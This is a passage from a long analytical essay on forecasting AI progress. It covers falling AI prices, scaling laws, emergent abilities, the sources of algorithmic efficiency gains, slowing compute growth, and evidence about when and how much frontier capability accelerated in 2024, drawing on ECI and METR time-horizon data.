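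The comparison probably makes AI look more exceptional than it is. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that the AI data begin in 2023, with earlier figures extrapolated, while the computing data end in 2001 and the electricity data in 1973. The comparison therefore sets a few years of AI prices beside decades of prices for other technologies, which also had fast periods. The cost of sequencing a human genome, for example, fell from about $7 million in October 2007 to under $10,000 four years later, as new machines replaced the old method. It fell more than fivefold a year, nearly three times the rate in the table on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster who extended the slower trend in 2007 would have missed this drop, and one who extended the fast period afterwards would have expected a genome to cost a few cents by 2020.

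The decline in AI prices may slow in the same way, because the price of each level of performance has fallen fastest when that level was new. According to Roodman and Bye, it falls by 66% a quarter at first (75-fold a year) and by 32% a quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year). They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The 13-fold average therefore depends on how many of the prices in the data are for new abilities. Some of the decline may also reflect companies selling at a loss, as the economist Nils Lehr pointed out in a comment on the summary.

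Other studies give different estimates of how fast prices fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which draws on more than 21,000 posted prices, finds that the measured speed "depends almost entirely on the method of measurement". The price per token (a word or piece of a word) has fallen, but reasoning models use so many tokens that what buyers pay has stagnated.

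These price series are a poor guide to how capable the best AI systems will be. A cost series works best when the product stays the same, as a kilowatt-hour of electricity does. Farmer and Lafond consider television sets a bad case because sets have improved enormously and their price does not reflect it. In AI, the improvement in quality is what needs to be forecast. Roodman holds the benchmark score fixed to make the prices comparable, but this removes any growth in capability from the series.

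Cheaper performance helps developers reach higher levels, because they can spend the savings on larger models and longer reasoning. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running benchmarks on new models stayed flat or rose even as each level of performance became cheaper. But falling prices don't determine how much capability the extra spending buys, and that amount can change. Prices also do not closely track capability over time. TechSpot reports that the cost of a given score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

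The price of a given benchmark score can be tracked only once a model has reached that score. At the end of 2023, nobody could have extrapolated the price of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, because no model could score that high.

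## What experiments show about innovations, compute and the speed of progress

To learn what improves the most capable models, researchers train models of different sizes with different methods and compare the results. Training loss, one measure of performance, improves very regularly with more computing power (compute). But the speed of progress also depends on how fast compute grows and when researchers find better methods. Most of the measured gains from better methods seem to come from very few of them.

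### Scaling laws

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 0.69 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of one half. Some researchers call this loss log-perplexity.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that loss falls along a power law as training compute grows. A common form of this scaling law is

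loss = E + k × C^(−α).

Here C is the compute, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers estimate E, k and α from experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found an α of 0.093 for small modern models. With that value, ten times as much compute removes 19% of the avoidable loss (the part above E), and halving the avoidable loss takes about 1,700 times as much. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found an α of 0.154 using different data, which means that halving the avoidable loss takes 90 times as much compute.

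Forecasts from such laws can be accurate over a wide range. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But a scaling law, like an experience curve, doesn't include dates, so a forecaster still has to predict how fast compute will grow and whether a better method will change k or α.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A drop of 0.15 would take almost seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate.

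One explanation, from a forum comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research and spare computing capacity at once. The curve may also be partly an artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) calls this unlikely, but notes that OpenAI used little test data and changed how its models divide text into tokens.

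### From loss to abilities

Loss is an unreliable guide to what a model can do. Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic made this point in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). The loss of OpenAI's GPT-3 models fell steadily with size, but their accuracy at adding three-digit numbers stayed below 1% in models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), then reached 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. In the same year, Jason Wei and colleagues collected many similar cases of what they called emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and impossible to forecast by extending the smaller models' scores.

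Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that most of these leaps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, independently of the others, and earns credit only if all L tokens are right. Then

score = p^L.

If all ten tokens of an answer must be right, raising p, the chance of getting each token right, from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts the score from 0.1% to 3%, and raising it to 0.9 lifts the score to 35%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. The jumps they re-examined disappeared when they gave partial credit.

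Partial credit can therefore give forecasters an early signal that all-or-nothing scores don't. It doesn't show how fast p will rise, and someone who needs a completely correct answer will still see the model go quickly from useless to useful.

The blog post *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (2022) tested whether a task's improvement in one scale-up predicts its improvement in the next. Google had trained its PaLM model with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Across tasks, the gain from the first scale-up explained only 4% of the variation in the gain from the second. Correlations were also close to zero for two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla.

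Commenters blamed noisy scores. Random luck in the middle-sized model's score raises one gain and lowers the other, which pushes the correlation down. If the tasks' true gains vary with variance τ², stay the same in both scale-ups, and each score has noise of variance v, then

correlation = (τ² − v) / (τ² + 2v).

Pure noise gives a correlation of −0.5 between successive gains, and the correlation is zero when the noise is as large as the real differences. According to the post, the two effects are unlikely to cancel so exactly in every data set. But the S-shaped path of benchmark scores can also hide a pattern, since a small gain may come just before a large one. One recent gain was a poor predictor of the next for these models, but forecasters might do better with more model sizes and less noisy scores.

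In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed published attempts to predict larger models' task scores from those of smaller models, and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change how scores scaled.

OpenAI's 2026 data support the same conclusion. Yang Liang (2026) reported for the Chinese technology site DoNews that OpenAI associates a loss of about 0.91 with effective step-by-step reasoning, below 0.8 with major advances in hacking and higher mathematics, and about 0.76 with solving long-standing open problems. Pachocki expects further new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

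Even the size of these steps is uncertain, because nobody knows E, the loss that no model can avoid on this data. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removes 37% of the avoidable loss if E is 0.5, and 71% if E is 0.7.

Models with the same loss can also differ greatly in ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of later training. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured this effect in reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those with equal loss, the ECI rose 52% as fast as it did among the most capable downloadable reasoning models, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers uncertain, even a perfect forecast of loss would miss about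 half of their progress.

### A few large innovations

Better training methods let developers reach the same loss with less compute. If an old method needs compute C and a new one needs C/f, the efficiency gain is f. Gundlach and colleagues tried to work out which innovations produced the efficiency gains in pretraining between 2012 and 2023.

Researchers started with a small Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and replaced its modern parts with older ones, one at a time. The parts replaced included the way the model keeps track of word order, the functions inside its artificial neurons, the method for keeping its internal numbers in a workable range, and the rule for updating its parameters. Most of the modern parts improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested improvements made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older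 design that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of the improvements overlapped.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy target loss and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extending the fitted lines to the larger training runs of 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times. The gain grows because the two designs have different exponents. If avoidable loss falls as C^(−α) for the old design and C^(−β) for the new one, then

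efficiency gain ∝ C^(β/α − 1),

where C is the compute that the new design uses. If β is a third larger than α, each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the gain. An innovation that looks modest in a small experiment can therefore be very valuable in a large one.

The other innovation that helps mainly at scale is a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Kaplan's law favoured larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that developers should increase both in equal proportion, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. The two rules give similar results for small models but diverge for large ones.

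For a 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate these gains:

| Innovation | Efficiency gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| From Kaplan's balance of size and data to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else in the estimate | 2.6× | 12% |

The total is about 3,360 times, and 88% of it comes from two innovations. This concentration is the opposite of what we would expect from Christiano's picture of many small contributions. If such innovations arrive at random, two in eleven years are consistent with an average wait of 18 months to 45 years, so forecasters can infer almost nothing from the record about when the next one will come.

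Even so, a large innovation need not cause a large jump in capability. A 77-fold gain is worth about three years of compute growth at 4.1 times a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues use. That is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. As compute grows, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM also increases by about 63% a year without any further discovery. Measured by the compute an LSTM would need, progress therefore speeds up from 4.1 times a year to 6.7 times. On a chart, this would look like a modest jump followed by a trend break.

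The 2023 estimates extend the scaling lines by a factor of roughly 100,000 in compute. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and, at the usual 20 tokens per parameter, would take about 10¹⁷ operations to train. Over that distance, a small error in the LSTM's exponent would greatly change the total. The two innovations still account for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues make the difference between the exponents 25% larger or smaller.

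### Many small improvements

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, provides a record of smaller innovations. Contestants race to train a 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss on eight Nvidia H100 chips. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025), the best time fell from 45 minutes in 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025. Contestants combined a dozen or more changes, including a new parameter-update rule called Muon, less precise arithmetic and shortcuts in how the model uses earlier text.

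The record then stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025. A commenter on the post wrote that, after a 15-fold improvement in about eight months, people thought the competition had run out of large gains. Over the next three months, the record fell by more than a fifth, to 2 minutes 20 seconds.

Training speed first rose at an annualized rate of 58-fold, then hardly at all, and then at about 2.7-fold. Most individual steps were small, yet a forecaster who extended the latest rate would have been badly wrong twice within a year. The speedrun therefore supports the idea that many small innovations add up, but gives little reason to expect them to do so at a constant rate.

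The speedrun measures time rather than compute, so it rewards changes that merely keep the chips busier. Contestants can also tune their methods to its single target. At least one major idea, Muon, has proved useful elsewhere. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a version of it to train its much larger Kimi K2 model.

Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data, which is another source of gains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and data collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses are not comparable when the training data differ. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. The smaller gain from models fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that changes to the Transformer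 since 2017 have added little efficiency.

Patel and Han doubt that data matters as much at the frontier as it does for small models. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor material, whereas a large one can learn from a bigger, less carefully filtered collection. They also think better model designs mainly helped by making larger training runs possible, since bigger runs tend to become unstable or exceed the chips' memory. Comparing designs at a fixed small size doesn't measure that benefit.

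### The dispute over yearly efficiency gains

Forecasters usually summarise these innovations in one number, the yearly gain in efficiency. In 2013, Katja Grace compared progress in areas such as chess programs and physics simulations, and concluded that improvements were mostly incremental and fairly smooth over several years. Hernandez and Brown (2020) quote her conclusion in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet in image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

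The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted scaling laws to hundreds of published models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a range of 2 to 22 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar figures for the yearly gain in efficiency: a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about threefold from *The Price of Progress*.

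| Estimate | Period | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.8× (range 1.5–64×) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han, small models, data and design together | 2019–2025 | 1.9× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Recent open models | About 3× |
| Amodei | 2025 | About 4× |

Most of these figures are between 2 and 4, but they do not measure the same thing. Gundlach and colleagues' work suggests that the result depends on compute and on the older method used for comparison. For example, many recent models use a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant twofold improvement on an ordinary Transformer. If developers keep using the same design in ever-larger training runs, its efficiency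 gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold, which counts as no further progress, but its gain over an LSTM grows by 63% a year.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains how a company could overestimate its gains in this way. In his invented example, a 2026 model uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the 2025 methods would need 10²⁶ to match it, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But at the 10²⁵ operations used for the 2025 model, the new methods would be only 2.5 times as efficient. The rest of the apparent gain comes from using more compute. Davidson thinks the distortion is small for companies that compare models every few months, because compute grows little in between.

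*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only once there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, even a sudden improvement in algorithms, for instance from AI-led research, would raise capability only as fast as compute grew.

The choice of efficiency estimate has a large effect on long-range forecasts. If compute grows 4-fold a year, effective compute, the product of compute and efficiency, grows about 8-fold a year when efficiency improves 2.1-fold and 16-fold when it improves 4-fold. After three years, the two forecasts differ by a factor of about seven.

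### What small experiments miss

Kaplan's law shows the risk of relying on small experiments. It described loss accurately over the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, but the split of compute it recommended between model size and data was wrong for larger models. Later researchers found that the error arose because the original study used small models, left some parameters out of its count, and used a poorly chosen training schedule. Developers who followed the recommended split wasted more compute as their models grew.

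Small experiments can also lead researchers to discard good ideas. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods may hurt performance in small models but improve it in large ones, so researchers would need an expensive test to discover their value. If so, slower growth in compute would slow discovery as well as reduce the benefits of existing methods. Outsiders would have little warning, since few can afford such tests.

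Comparisons between old and new methods also depend on how well researchers tune each one. Gundlach and colleagues found it almost impossible to scale up a Transformer with large batches of data and an older rule for updating its weights, yet other researchers have made the older rule work nearly as well as the modern one by choosing better settings. Researchers have spent years tuning Transformers and much less time tuning large LSTMs, so some of the Transformer's apparent advantage could come from better tuning.

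Pretraining experiments also leave out later training, including the reasoning training that contributed to the faster progress since 2024. By one estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the change to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, a gain that no scaling law for pretraining loss could have predicted.

### If compute grows more slowly

Training compute for notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data (2026). Growth rates multiply, so their logarithms add. If c is the yearly growth factor for compute and e the one for efficiency, then

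growth rate of effective compute = ln(c) + ln(e).

Suppose efficiency improves 3-fold a year and annual growth in compute falls from 4-fold to 2.5-fold. Combined growth then falls from 12-fold to 7.5-fold a year, and its natural logarithm falls 19%, from 2.48 to 2.01. If growth in the ECI slowed by the same proportion, the index would gain 11.4 points a year instead of 14, and a three-year forecast that ignored the slowdown would be 8 points too high.

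That calculation assumes that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate. If efficiency's logarithmic growth rate instead falls by the same proportion as compute's, efficiency will improve only 2.1-fold a year. The combined rate then falls by 34%, and the three-year forecast is 14 points too high, although neither case involves a jump.

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker examine this stronger effect in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that spending on compute also drives discoveries, because researchers need compute for experiments. Since compute and METR's time horizon both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, their model implies that the logarithm of the time horizon rises in proportion to that of compute. If OpenAI's compute grows as the company projects, AI would reach some long time horizons years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.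 The result depends on the assumption that algorithms cannot keep improving rapidly without more compute. People who expect AI to speed up its own development dispute that assumption.

Growth in the supply of new AI chips has already slowed once. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. The 2023 surge followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Nvidia's H100 chips accounted for much of it. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say these signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

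These figures are for additions. Total installed capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will gradually slow towards that rate.

Growth in chip sales has been a poor guide to the speed of AI progress so far. It slowed in 2024, the year the ECI began to rise faster. Chips take time to install, and companies use many of them to serve customers rather than to train models. A leading developer's computing power can also grow faster than the industry's if the developer takes a larger share of the chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, while the world's total tripled in 2025. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports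 that Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

A company's computing capacity cannot grow faster than the world's indefinitely. A company that started with a tenth of the world's capacity and grew 4-fold a year, while the total grew 2.5-fold, would need all of the world's capacity within five years. Its growth would have to slow before then, even if the global trend held.

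Developers can also speed up progress temporarily by moving compute from one use to another. Reasoning training at first used so little compute that companies could expand it much faster than their total compute grew. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, OpenAI, Anthropic and others said in early 2025 that they could keep up that pace for only one or two more years. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026) also predicted that the time horizon would grow more slowly from 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable part of the compute budget. The limit is real, but growth in the ECI had not slowed by November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above the trend for reasoning models.

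## The change in the speed of frontier AI progress in 2024

The speed of frontier AI progress roughly doubled during 2024. There is good evidence that progress sped up, but estimates of when range from early 2023 to October 2024, and estimates of how much range from a 40% increase to a tripling. Forecasters need these details because a sudden jump that soon fades and a lasting increase in the rate of progress lead to very different scores three years later.

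### Four measures and eight curves

The most thorough test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, Epoch AI's index of several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index built from WeirdML. An upward bend in the logarithm of the time horizon means that the time horizon is doubling faster.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. Three were a single straight line, a line that could bend once, and separate lines for reasoning models and all other models. The other five steepened continuously, ranging from a line with a slight upward curve to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

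A flexible curve can always match past data closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and compared the predictions with later scores. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated the comparison, continuing until the data ran out. Its main measure was the typical error for models released within six months of the last one in the fit. Epoch AI also selected the data in four different ways, one of which prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

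Progress sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across these three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

The pair of lines benefits from hindsight. In June 2024 there were no reasoning models, so nobody could have drawn the second line. Epoch AI also chose its list of curves in 2026, when the change was already visible. The test is therefore good evidence that the speed changed, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the change.

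A single straight line best predicted WeirdML scores. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for the benchmark's unusually tight limits, which allow only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. But the three measures that did speed up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, works best on such tasks. Progress on work that is harder to check may have sped up less.

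### Why several curves fit equally well

On any one measure, several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. Suppose an index gains 8 points a year for two years and then 16 points a year for two more. The best-fitting parabola stays within 1.5 points of this path, which is less than the uncertainty in most models' scores. If both continue, they are 3 points apart after another six months, 6 after a year and 28 after three years, because the parabola keeps getting steeper while the path still gains 16 points a year.

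The time horizon has the same problem. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis from early 2026, fitted four curve shapes to METR's results and found that all four matched about equally well. If the logarithm of the horizon follows a straight line, the horizon reaches one month of human work in September 2028 and 125 years in July 2032. If it follows a parabola, the dates are November 2027 and December 2029. A third shape, which levels off, almost never reaches either. These dates come from METR's newer measurements, which begin around the time of the change. With the older measurements added, the four shapes still fitted about equally well, but the data showed a visible kink that is hard to match with a single smooth curve.

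### From April to September 2024

Epoch AI had reported the acceleration earlier, in a study with data up to December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the ECI scores of the 17 models that had each set a new record on the index since December 2021. Of the 5,000 meeting points it tried, 8 April 2024 gave the best fit, with progress of 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after. The date puzzled readers because OpenAI did not release the first reasoning models until September.

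Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis, the source of the speeds of 6 and 14 points a year (6.4 and 14.2 before rounding), used separate lines that did not have to meet. On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the other.

Much of the difference in dates comes from requiring the two lines to meet, which can make a small step up in September look like a change of slope the previous winter or spring. If progress steps up by J points and its slope rises by Δ points a year at the same moment, the lines will meet roughly J/Δ years before that moment. Here J/Δ is 4.7/7.8, or 0.6 years, which moves the apparent break from September back to February 2024.

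However, non-reasoning models had also begun to improve faster before September. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024, the record rose by 1.4 points. From then until GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the best non-reasoning models gained 10 points, or about 11 a year. The figure of 6 points a year averages a period of almost no progress with one almost as fast as the period that followed. Epoch AI notes that several changes came within a few months of each other, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer, and that the distinction between reasoning and other models is not perfectly clear.

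Progress may also have been fast before the standstill. In the data for the first study, the record score rose from 109 in December 2021 to 126 with GPT-4, or about 13 points a year. Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023, because those models were tested on few of the benchmarks. If the early scores are roughly right, 2024 seems to have ended a one-year lull rather than a long slow period, and the rate of progress has changed more than once in five years.

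### How much evidence a break needs

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so analysts need a rule for deciding whether the improvement is large enough to be real. Epoch AI used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which, leaving out a constant, is

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln(n).

Here n is the number of data points, RSS is the sum of the squared errors and k is the number of quantities fitted to the data. A lower BIC is better. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second rises with k. A straight line needs two fitted quantities, while a line with one bend needs four: a starting level, two slopes and the date of the bend. With 17 points, the two extra quantities add 5.7 to the second term.

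The bend reduced the squared errors by about 42%, which lowered the first term by 9. Overall, the BIC fell from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI converts this into odds of 5.7 to 1 in favour of the bend, for someone who initially thought the bend and the straight line equally likely. For someone who initially thought the bend a quarter as likely as the straight line, the odds would be only 1.4 to 1. When Epoch AI drew random samples from the 17 points and repeated the comparison, it favoured the bent line about 80% of the time. The 90% range for the date of the bend was March 2023 to August 2024.

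This is moderate evidence, and the calculation probably overstates it a little. It treats the date of the change as one ordinary fitted quantity, although searching thousands of dates gives many chances to mistake noise for a bend. It also treats the errors as independent, although a lasting shock would push every later score in the same direction. In the random walk with drift described earlier, with shocks of 3 points, the average speeds of two successive two-year periods typically differ by 3 points a year by chance. A difference as large as the 7 points a year that Epoch AI found would occur in about one in fifty such records if the analyst fixed the date beforehand, and more often if the analyst chose it after seeing the data.

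A change of speed is also hard to see soon after it happens. Two trends that differ by 8 points a year are only 4 points apart after six months. In 2024, the 90% range for a single model's score typically extended several points either side of the estimate. GPT-4o's range, for example, was 124 to 131.

Several models together give a better estimate. The scores of record-setting reasoning models have scattered around their trend line by about 1.2 points, and about seven such models have appeared each year. Four of them spread over six months would give the slope with a typical error of about 3 points a year. Seven over a year would reduce the error to 1.4, making a change of 8 points a year easy to detect. The real change took much longer to confirm than the two to three months in Epoch AI's simulations, partly because the ECI did not exist until 2025.

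### The same change in the time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported a doubling time of about seven months, based on METR's original record, which starts with GPT-2 in 2019. The paper noted that the doubling time was shorter when calculated using only models from 2024 and 2025, and it presented this faster trend alongside the longer one as a possible source of error in its forecast. At the time of publication, the first reasoning models were six months old, and only about six data points supported the faster trend.

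In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had seen arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning might raise the horizon to eight hours by that August. GPT-5 reached just over two hours, and he noted that there had been no very large jumps in progress that year.

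When METR replaced some of its tasks and added others in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since the start of 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The time-horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the line between them steeper. The table compares the estimates.

| Analysis | Measure | Start of the faster period | Speed relative to before |
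|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, first study | ECI | April 2024 | 1.9× |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | ECI | September 2024 | 2.2× |
| Epoch AI, first study | Time horizon | October 2024 | 1.4× |
| ryan_greenblatt | Time horizon | January 2025 | 1.6× |
| METR, old tasks | Time horizon | January 2024 | 1.8× |
| METR, new tasks | Time horizon | January 2024 | 2.2× |

The METR rows understate the change because they compare the recent doubling time with the average since 2019, which includes the fast period. However, METR chose January 2024 as the starting point for convenience and did not estimate it from the data.

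The date of the change is even less certain for the time horizon than for the ECI. If an analyst fits a line with one bend thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of METR's frontier models, the median date of the bend is late April 2024. Hardly any dates fall after mid-May, but a quarter fall before about 20 February, and 5% fall at or before the start of 2023. Later dates are rare because a conventional model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised the record sharply before OpenAI released its reasoning models. In METR's original figures, it raised the longest horizon from about 9 minutes to 19 in June 2024, and o1-preview raised it only to 22 in September.

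A single measurement cannot settle such questions, because its error bars are about a factor of two each way and, after six months, a horizon that doubles every 89 days is only 2.2 times as long as one that doubles every 196 days. METR says the error bars are somewhat narrower when it compares one model with another.

Errors that affect all models equally matter less, because they move the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though some errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The check could not rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and affect the slope.

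### Whether the measures created the bend

The time horizon and the ECI could share a distortion, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation. METR's shortest tasks are single steps in software work, while its longer tasks require many steps in a row. Small improvements in reliability at each step therefore have a larger effect on long tasks, just as they do when answers of many tokens are scored all-or-nothing. A steady gain in reliability could look like an acceleration as models moved from the short tasks to the long ones, which they did around 2024. The ECI may have a similar problem, since many benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the new models' strengths. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML, a single benchmark, fits this explanation as well as it fits Epoch AI's.

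Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another irregularity by estimating how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI and comparing this with how long the task takes a person. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The horizons of frontier models moved through most of this 2-to-30-minute range in 2024.

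However, this does not explain away the acceleration in METR's published figures. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's horizons follow their own estimates of the models' ability almost exactly, because METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. The published figures are questionable as lengths of time in that range, but they still show ability rising faster from 2024.

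New kinds of tests may have exaggerated the change, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. The time horizon of frontier models kept doubling at the faster pace in 2025, after it had grown longer than the shortest tasks.

### The argument that growth was levelling off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, gave the opposite reading of METR's data. They argued that reasoning had produced a temporary surge and that progress could soon level off. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, the last of them GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025:

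horizon = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))).

L is the ceiling, k sets the steepness, and m is the inflection point, the date when growth stops speeding up and starts to slow. They estimated m to be 6 June 2025, which had already passed. The curve reaches half its ceiling at m, and the best models that spring and summer had horizons of roughly 90 to 110 minutes, so the ceiling was a little over three hours.

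METR had considered such curves and rejected them, because it saw no sign of a slowdown and because tiny differences in the data produce very different ceilings. The ceiling is this sensitive because, well before the inflection point, the horizon is approximately Le^(−km) × e^(kt), an ordinary exponential. The data then determine the product Le^(−km) but not L and m separately, so a high ceiling (L) with a late inflection point (m) fits about as well as a low ceiling with an early one.

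Ge and colleagues found an early inflection point largely because they minimised squared errors in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. A 20% error on a model with a 160-minute horizon is 32 minutes, while a 100% error on a model with a 5-minute horizon is 5 minutes. When these errors are squared, the first counts 41 times as much as the second. Their curve therefore mostly describes the last few models, whose horizons had risen by similar numbers of minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing their errors with METR's is unfair for this reason, and that they tested the curve only on the data they fitted it to.

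New results soon contradicted the curve. In December 2025, before the paper appeared, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but with a range wide enough to include the ceiling. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, the date printed on the paper. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated this model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the low end is well above the ceiling.

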